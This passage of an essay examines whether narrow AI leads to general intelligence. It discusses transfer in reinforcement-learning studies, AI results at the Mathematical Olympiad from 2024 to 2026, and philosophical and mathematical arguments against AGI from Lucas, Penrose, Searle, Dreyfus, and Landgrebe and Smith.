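Transfer and forgetting are then the same process, with different results depending on what the new problem requires. This account also explains why supervised training does more damage than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes every strategy that earns the reward more likely and preserves their likelihood relative to one another, while supervised training makes only the strategies in the worked solutions more likely.

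In this account, training never creates a strategy, but that is an assumption of the mathematics, which starts from a fixed list of strategies. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as tests that give models many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's success on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. So the untrained model could already find nearly all of these solutions, and training mostly helped it find them in fewer attempts. On BoxNet, a very hard task for the untrained model, training raised success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The gain might reflect a new ability, or a strategy so rare that 1,024 attempts had often missed it.

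Cheng and colleagues also compared the trained and untrained models' solutions to 240 questions. The trained model used fewer distinct approaches per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the untrained model's 3.24. About 13% of its responses took an approach that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the untrained model never uses that approach.

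### Where transfer is weak

If training mainly brings out what a model already has, transfer should be strong in subjects that its original training text covered well and weak in the others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found roughly this. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects at a time, and tested it on all four. The table gives the change in percentage points:

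| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems concern islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Training the model on them improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training had included a great deal of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use that knowledge. Its performance on logic and puzzles, which they think were rarer in the original training, improved much less unless it was trained on them directly.

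The science column is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The model scored around 10% on GPQA before mathematics training and 19.6% after, but random guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning, similarly concludes that using reinforcement learning to train reasoning mainly draws out knowledge the model already has, and that it brings little benefit across subjects in areas like abstract logic where the original training was sparse.

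*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which tests whether a model can predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, reports a more favourable result. After the model was trained only on command-line sessions, its score there rose from 32.8 to 47.0. It also improved in three environments it hadn't been trained on: software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to external tools (53.5 to 58.5). The researchers attribute this to general knowledge about how environments behave, such as how errors spread, because the formats had little in common. That may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which looks more like the model using knowledge it already had than learning something new.

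Robotics had already produced evidence of a different kind of transfer. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a large group of academic laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment and trained single models on the mixture. In laboratories with little data, one such model succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories with plenty of data, that model was too small to benefit from the mixture, and only a much larger one did. Most of the recordings showed arms picking up and moving objects, so the skill transferred more between robots than between tasks.

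All of these language experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and results for the largest models might differ. Yang and colleagues found that mathematics training after science training cut the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, whereas mathematics training beforehand raised it slightly. This effect of training order would also have to be checked on the largest models.

### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

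The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) offers a comparison between specialised and general systems at full scale. Each year it sets school students six new problems, each worth seven points and requiring a written proof.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's problems, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and trained on each proof it found. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. The systems needed up to three days for other problems, while students have two sessions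 of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

A year later Google DeepMind used a version of its general-purpose model Gemini instead. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and finished within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. The model explored several approaches in parallel before answering. An experimental language model from OpenAI also scored 35. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said that researchers had spent years getting the systems for Go and poker to master one narrow domain. He said that OpenAI's model wasn't specific to the IMO and that its new techniques were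 general-purpose.

Gemini's Olympiad result drew on specialised training as well as general ability. Google DeepMind had given Gemini extra training on theorem-proving data, a selected collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. The models that *MathArena* (2025) evaluated on the same problems scored below 40%, compared with 83% for the two companies' systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Gemini's result realised a potential that available models already had. On that reading, the Olympiad looks much like the small experiments, in that a broad model already has most of the ability and focused work brings it out.

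The remaining gap closed in July 2026. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported that the Chinese company's dots-note-3.0 earned all 42 points. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), while only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one. The American investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said all four got full marks.

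Computing power, data and training methods all changed between 2024 and 2026, so the scores can't isolate the effect of transfer. Still, they are quite good evidence against Nick Szabo's expectation that specialised machines would easily beat a general one at any task worth paying for, because a general model overtook the specialists in their own field within a year.

### Extending specialists or reusing their methods

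There is very little evidence that specialist programs will become general as engineers extend them or join them together, which is what people may mean when they say that limited AI leads to AGI. Deep Blue was specialized even in its hardware, which included chips that IBM had designed for chess.

To extend AlphaGeometry 2, a specialist geometry program, its designers had to enlarge the formal language in which it represents problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that this raised the share of Olympiad geometry problems the language could express from 66% to 88%. Even at 100%, the program would still have been limited to geometry. Together, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof could solve whatever either could solve alone, but the combinatorics problems remained unsolved.

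The claim can also mean that people use techniques and hardware developed for limited purposes to train broad models. The evidence for this is much better. AlphaProof's learning algorithm came from AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper mainly about translation. The chips that made large neural networks affordable were developed from video game chips. In each case a method or hardware carried over, but the original skill did not, so AlphaProof, for example, can't play Go.

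By 2024, broad models were also contributing to the success of specialist systems. AlphaProof started from a language model that already had general training, and a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into formal language for it to train on. AlphaGeometry 2 also contained a language model based on Gemini.

The first-step fallacy is a good objection to the idea that specialized systems grow into AGI, but a weak objection to the idea that AGI research can reuse chips and methods developed for narrower purposes. The tree-climbing monkey in Stuart Dreyfus's analogy left nothing a rocket engineer could use, whereas video game makers paid for much of the development of the chips that AI researchers later needed. But reuse only partly supports the claim that AGI arrives without anyone aiming at it, because many of the people who put these chips and methods to broader use wanted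 a general system.

When ability doesn't transfer to a subject, developers can also add that subject to the training. In the study by Yang and colleagues, training on 5,000 logic problems raised the model's score on the logic test from 21% to 98%, when no other subject had raised it above 33%. Training one model on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic worked about as well as training a separate model for each. In the study's comparison of finished models, the mixture scored 95% on logic against 88% for separate training, slightly higher on science, and two points lower on mathematics.

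A developer can fill many gaps like this if somebody notices each one and can supply problems with checkable answers. That may often be enough for commercial purposes. But an AGI has to handle unfamiliar tasks, including ones that nobody thought to put in the training mixture, and the weak transfer to logic and puzzles suggests that filling gaps one at a time may not prepare a model for them.

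## Philosophical arguments that machines cannot have general intelligence

Neither competition nor transfer can lead to AGI if machines are incapable of general intelligence. Vinge took two arguments for this seriously. Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could establish, and John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Hubert Dreyfus, who accused early AI researchers of the first-step fallacy, argued that intelligence rests on skill and common sense that nobody can write down as rules. All three arguments apply only to computers running programs, so they don't rule out other kinds of artificial mind.

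### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas put forward the mathematical objection in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), and Penrose revived it in books published in 1989 and 1994. It depends on the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if the rules never lead to both a statement and its denial.

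Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G. That is the denial of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

Lucas's argument then has four steps:

1. A computer follows definite rules, so whatever it can establish about arithmetic corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
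2. If that system is consistent, there is a sentence G that the computer can never establish.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can do something that the computer can't, so the computer isn't a complete model of the person's mind.

Adding G to the computer's assumptions doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a G of its own. A routine that adds such sentences forever doesn't help either, because the routine is a rule and Gödel's method applies to the system that includes it. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent can name any machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds something it can't do.

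Penrose's later version, summarised in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, supposes that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ should capture everything I can work out by assuming that I am F, but it can't prove that sentence. Penrose concluded that no such F exists, and that consciousness must arise from quantum processes that may take a revolution in physics to explain.

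Both versions depend on people knowing that their own reasoning is free of contradiction. Gödel's argument shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that much about its own system. To assert G outright, a person must also know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Lucas accepted that there is "no absolute proof" of consistency.

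People have good reason to think that simple systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, are consistent, so they can probably outdo a computer that is limited to those axioms. But such a computer is not a plausible model of a mathematician. A machine that matched a mathematician would correspond to a far more complicated system, and to outdo it, the mathematician would have to know that this system was also consistent. Experts have been wrong about much easier cases. Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

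The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that people might never understand the system behind their own thinking well enough to write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. On consistency, he replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop once they notice them. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine, unlike a person, would be ready to assert any statement, such as that we live on Mars.

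This reply has some force against a machine that draws every logical consequence of what it accepts. But a contradiction could sit unnoticed in a person's beliefs for a lifetime without leading to any beliefs about Mars. A language model can also contradict itself on one page and give sensible answers on the next, so it isn't the kind of theorem-producing machine that Lucas described, even though the computer running it follows exact rules. Turing had already suggested in 1951 that mathematicians can't have the ability to sometimes find an entirely new method without also risking mistakes.

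A similar argument applies to people. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody concludes that Lucas lacks general intelligence.

Gödel concluded that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical questions that no human mind could ever settle. Koellner points out that Gödel did not argue that his theorems show the mind can't be mechanised. The logician Wesley Wrigley also rejects Penrose's inference in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*. Rapaport reports in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

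But suppose they are right. Lucas thought that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, just not every piece at once, and he admitted that the question each machine cannot answer is rather trivial. A computer with only this weakness would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would even be a competent mathematician, since AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove.

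Penrose's physics would be a bigger obstacle. If ordinary understanding depended on processes that no computer can simulate, computers might fall short in many other ways. Gödel's theorem doesn't support that wider claim, which needs evidence from neuroscience. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) replies in *The Singularity* that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so even if Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build devices that exploit the same quantum processes. Lucas also allowed that people might one day create something from silicon that has a mind of its own.

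### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it, and Schank's programs could give similar answers. Some researchers held that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) tried to refute this claim with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

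Searle argues that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He knows no Chinese, and imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules specify which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to Searle, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the ones he returns are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, even though he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program.

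The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's argument depends mostly on that answer, which assumes that if a person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the person's head does either. Defenders of the systems reply deny this assumption, so Searle seems to beg the question, as he accuses them of doing. He says that the Chinese-speaking part of him would know only that one squiggle follows another, but that part can also explain, in Chinese, why the man didn't pay for his hamburger.

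The thought experiment also gives a misleading idea of scale. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need more than 6,000 years to do the arithmetic for one of them. This doesn't prove that the process involves understanding, but our sense of what a man with a rulebook could understand is a poor guide to a process this large.

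According to the robot reply, symbols get their meaning from contact with the world, so a computer that controlled a robot with cameras and limbs would understand. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera and some he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. The dispute is again about whether to look for understanding in Searle or in the robot.

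Searle denies that even a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would understand Chinese. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with each connection corresponding to a synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation leaves out the brain's "causal powers", which produce understanding. Rapaport objects that this is circular, since Searle identifies these powers only by the understanding and other mental states they produce. Searle thinks it is an empirical question which other materials have them, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He says that machines can think, because people are machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too.

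Searle assumes that the answers from the Chinese room are perfect. Even if he were right, then, an AGI could exist that did the work without understanding it. His argument could rule out AGI only if AGI is defined as requiring understanding or consciousness, and then only for machines that rely on a program alone. Chalmers avoids the problem by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, on the grounds that systems with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

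Searle's argument threatens the singularity less than Vinge thought. Vinge did write of computers that are "awake", and the argument would count against that if the computers had only their programs to make them so. But the runaway progress that Vinge forecast needs only machines good at designing better machines, and a chip designed without understanding would run just as fast. Searle is a more serious problem for Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with computers. If Searle is right, someone who gradually moved their thinking onto a computer might end up with a machine that behaves as they would have but understands nothing.

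### Skill, common sense and the body

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with an important AI programme, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964. The next year he submitted a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the programme's leaders thought was nonsense. He expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. His main argument was that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it without being able to state it. Since a programmer can only give a computer knowledge that someone has stated, he concluded that computers will always lack a large part of human intelligence.

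*Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) takes its example of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Cyclists who start to fall to the left turn the handlebars to the left, and stay upright by riding in a series of small curves. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of each curve should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and knowing it wouldn't make them ride better.

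Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules while experts mostly don't. Experts who try to explain what they do tend to fall back on beginners' rules. This was a good criticism of programs like MYCIN, whose designers tried to write down specialists' knowledge, and it helps explain why such programs were hard to extend.

Dreyfus's argument doesn't apply to systems that learn from examples. A neural network can learn to recognise cats from pictures, without anyone writing down how to do it. Fjelland concedes that computers can handle tacit knowledge, and gives DeepMind's AlphaGo as a clear case. Expert Go players often can't say more about a strong position than that it has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions well enough to defeat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Rapaport observes that even the programmers of such networks usually can't state the patterns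 the networks rely on, which closely resembles the human expertise Dreyfus described. The computer still follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but these aren't rules about Go or cats, and Dreyfus's argument requires that following them can't produce skill at Go or at recognising cats.

Fjelland therefore relies on another of Dreyfus's claims, that computers "are not in the world". They have no body or childhood and belong to no culture. Fjelland says AlphaGo's tacit knowledge concerns an idealised world of numbers and fixed rules, unlike the one people live in.

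Part of Fjelland's case is that computers can't answer causal questions, because they can't intervene. Correlated data alone may not show which of two things causes the other, or whether something else causes both. People often find out by intervening, as the physician John Snow did in London in the 1850s when he sealed a pump he suspected of spreading cholera. Google's researchers, by contrast, tried to track influenza through correlated web searches. By 2013 their model was estimating twice as many visits to doctors as the American health authorities reported, probably because it was partly detecting winter rather than influenza.

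Fjelland is right that correlations are often not enough, but most people's causal knowledge doesn't come from their own interventions. They know that smoking causes lung cancer because somebody told them. As Fjelland explains, the researchers who established it couldn't ethically or practically assign people to smoke for decades, so they compared people with and without the disease. Programs can also intervene. AlphaGo tried out moves and learned from the results, and an AI agent that changes one line of code and runs the program again is doing a small experiment. Fjelland would no doubt say that these are narrow worlds, but they show that the ability to act on one's surroundings is a matter of degree.

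Fjelland's other point is about understanding people. He borrows an example from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist treats a waiting room full of terrified patients who only get worse. The reader then learns that the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. The setting immediately explains the patients' terror, which no study of their brain chemistry would have done. That seems correct, but the reader gets the setting from a sentence of text. Fjelland would reply that readers can use the sentence only because they have lived among other people. How much of that background a machine can get from text is an empirical question that the example doesn't answer.

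His evidence is badly out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual prize for humanlike conversation five times, whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. Mitsuku called the question dumb but couldn't explain why. Its developer had written its responses largely by hand, so its failure supports Dreyfus's original complaint about written rules but has little bearing on systems that learn. Today's language models answer questions like this easily.

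Dreyfus's strongest claim was that a computer without a body, a childhood or a culture could not acquire intelligence at all. Language models make that very hard to maintain, though they do get a good deal of human culture from text. A weaker claim may still be true, that some abilities, perhaps handling objects or reading a tense meeting, require experience of acting in the world. AGI would then require robots or very good simulations, and some equivalent of an upbringing. Ordinary office software wouldn't grow into AGI by itself, which would be a real problem for the momentum claim. But AGI would still be possible, and Chalmers notes that Dreyfus could accept that the brain is a mechanical system that doesn't follow symbolic rules.

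### Existing brains as evidence that AGI is possible

General intelligence already exists in human brains, which are physical objects. Chalmers builds two arguments on this. The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, that is, to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
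3. If they do, there will be AI of at least human level.

He concludes that such AI will exist "before long", meaning within centuries, unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

Someone could reject the first premise by holding that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he finds little evidence that anything nonphysical controls behaviour in a way that a machine couldn't reproduce, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Searle denies that an emulation would have a mind, but his objection doesn't affect the third premise if intelligence is judged by behaviour.

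The second premise is the most doubtful. Chalmers supports it by saying that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems. But that doesn't guarantee that anyone will obtain the measurements or computing power needed to simulate a whole brain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can model a system as complex as the brain well enough, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. So the argument makes a strong case that AGI is possible but a much weaker one that it is practicable.

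Chalmers's evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He recognises that evolution might have needed an enormously complex history or a great deal of luck. Our existence doesn't rule out luck, because only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, and they'll always find that it arose on their own planet, even if this happens on one planet in a trillion. Our existence therefore shows that a physical process can produce general intelligence, but is little evidence of how hard it is. However, engineers don't have to start from the first cell, because they can study brains that already work and learn from what people have written.

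Neither argument helps much in predicting when or how AGI will arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The arguments also don't support the claim that limited AI leads to AGI, since someone could emulate a brain without using any chess program or office assistant. Emulation alone wouldn't be enough for Vinge's singularity. Chalmers points out that copying a human brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent, so people would have to run the copies faster, modify them or learn from them how to design something better.

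### What a proof of impossibility would require

Rapaport asks what it would take to show that AI must fail. He regards AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, meaning that some program could produce the same results. Failing to find such a program does not prove that none exists. Mathematicians prove that a problem is noncomputable by assuming that a program solves it and deriving a contradiction.

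The best-known example is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. So if D is given its own text, it stops exactly when H outputs no, meaning that D won't stop. H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

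Nobody has produced a proof like this about cognition that has won general acceptance, though Lucas and Penrose came closest. Rapaport allows a possible exception for conscious experience, but he thinks it may turn out to be a feature of how brains are built rather than an essential part of cognition. He also stresses that the brain doesn't have to be a computer for AI to succeed. If people solve geometry problems by spatial intuition that no program can copy, AI can still succeed by reaching the same answers in another way.

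This is a good reply to anyone who says that science or logic has already ruled out AGI, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is possible. Rapaport argues that "cognition" is too vague for anyone to prove theorems about it, and that critics would first have to define some essential part of it precisely. If a proof of impossibility could hardly exist anyway, its absence is little reason to think AGI is possible. The evidence that particular abilities are computable comes from programs that have them. Rapaport also grants that some of the problems may never be solved because of limits on time, money and human ingenuity, in which case AGI would be possible but not practicable.

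## The argument that the mind is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is a physical machine but hold that nobody will ever build its equal. They argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), the second edition of their 2022 book, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They answered their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* in October 2026.

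### Complex systems and logic systems

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to reproduce the behaviour of the human neurocognitive system (the brain and the mental abilities that depend on it) in software, which requires a mathematical model of that system.
2. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
3. No mathematics can adequately model a complex system.
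4. So AGI is impossible.

The need for a model comes from how computers work. A computer runs algorithms, and on Landgrebe and Smith's account an algorithm always implements some mathematical model. If nobody can obtain a model of the mind, faster hardware won't help.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A logic system may be very complicated, as a computer chip is, without being complex in their sense. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, goes through the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

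- Their parts and boundaries change over time.
- They have different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in them at once.
- Averaging over their possible states doesn't predict what they will do.
- An outside source of energy keeps them from settling down.
- The border between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones later.

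Living things generally have all seven. To show that mathematics can't handle such systems, the book mostly surveys the known kinds of model and argues that each one fails.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith make their case most precisely in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 10,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll it once each.

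Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average across players is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the group's average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

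Suppose everyone starts with $100 and plays 20 rounds. The expected wealth per player is $265, but a player with ten wins and ten losses has $35, and about three quarters of the players have lost money. A few very lucky players account for the high average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

The example also shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe this one completely. It becomes ergodic if we track the logarithm of wealth. Each round then adds 0.41 or subtracts 0.51, and the average change is a loss of about 0.05 whether we follow one player for a long time or many players for one round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurring patterns of this kind. They may be right, but they still have to show that the mind lacks such patterns,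 and calling it non-ergodic isn't enough to do that.

### From the gamble to machine learning

To train a model, developers adjust it until its average error on a set of known examples is low. This average is (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)/n, where each ℓ is the model's error on one of the n examples. Developers use it to estimate the model's expected error on new cases, but the estimate is reliable only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

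A spam filter that misjudges 1% of last year's email will probably do about as well on more email of the same kind. If spammers change their methods, though, its error rate could be 2% or 40%. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence always presents this problem, because people and their surroundings are complex systems. They argue that no sample of human behaviour is adequate, and that the cases a machine handles in use will always differ from its training data.

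They are right that the guarantee fails, but a machine can succeed without one. The model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics got better at programming, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. When the distribution changes, the theory predicts neither success nor failure, so researchers have to measure how well the model does.

Machines already do useful work in the unpredictable human world. Landgrebe's own company supplies systems that help insurers manage claims. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) describe a system that handles repair bills and simple letters, and explain that it works because the range of texts is very narrow. By that explanation, the obstacle is the breadth of text a system must handle. Language models have since handled a far wider range, and nothing in the mathematics of changing distributions shows where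 that range must stop growing.

### Universal approximation

Some defenders of AGI reply with a theorem about neural networks that George Cybenko and another group of mathematicians proved in 1989. With enough units, a network with a single layer between its input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can approximate it.

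Landgrebe and Smith make three points in answer:

- The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find it.
- It covers only a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas the situations people face are open-ended.
- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt in the case of intelligence.

The first two points seem correct. A network that closely matches a curve for inputs between 0 and 10 may be far off at 11, so the theorem is little reason to expect AGI. The point about stability is weaker. The same remark can call for different replies on different occasions, but a function can take the earlier conversation as part of its input, as language models do. The input would still lack the speaker's private memories and mood, but a machine needs those to predict what a particular person will say, not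 to give a sensible reply of its own.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

A second reply comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, an idea now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle holds, a computer could simulate it.

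Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture rather than a theorem. They also point out that a simulation would need the equations for the brain and its exact starting state. That means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or can make the measurements needed to produce one.

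This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principle makes AGI practicable. But Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and they write that their thesis is compatible with simulating a brain in principle, because they dispute only whether anyone can obtain the models. They therefore deny that AGI is practicable without refuting the claim that it is possible in principle, although their phrase "mathematically impossible" suggests something stronger.

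Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single course of events and couldn't forecast an open environment. Any living person has the same limits, so a machine that shared them would still be an AGI if it did everything else as well as a person.

### A limit of known mathematics

William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, thinks the book confuses the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems mathematically with the claim that no method for doing so could exist. Rapaport (2024) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but give evidence only for the first. The book repeatedly refers to "any known type of mathematical model" or "any existing form of mathematics".

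Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, but they derive no contradiction from the assumption that someone has modelled a mind. Their argument also differs in this way from the Ingenia theorem, which its proponents present as a proof that learning a human-like mind is intractable.

They do give a reason for thinking that new mathematics won't solve the problem. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says a solution would take a revolution more significant than the invention of the calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and remarks that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined the calculus either,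 though their descendants invented it.

Rapaport is right about the logic, but that does little by itself to show that AGI is practicable. If AGI had to wait for mathematics that nobody can yet imagine, it might be impracticable for centuries. The more important question is whether AGI needs a model of the mind at all.

### Whether AGI needs such a model

Rapaport argues that the mind's complexity doesn't rule out AGI, because an AGI only has to perform about as well as people do. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide, which human drivers don't have. Rapaport would compare the number of serious accidents, and would accept a car that had fewer than human drivers even if it sometimes crashed in ways they never would. People also misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies, but nobody concludes that they lack general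 intelligence.

He sometimes makes the book's position sound more extreme than it is. He takes an "adequate" model to mean a perfect one, but the definition Simon quotes from the book also allows approximate models whose errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument involves perfection at all. On a fairer reading, they claim that every approximation to the mind will be too poor to produce general intelligence.

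But how good an approximation has to be is an empirical matter. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, grant that machines can partially emulate complex systems, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Forecasts are useful a few days ahead but nearly useless for a particular street a month ahead. Simon gives an example from space flight. No general formula gives the exact paths of several bodies that attract one another, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, about 7 million miles away, and changed its course. Simon accepts that brains are much harder to model than asteroids, but the example shows that engineers can sometimes succeed without an exact solution.

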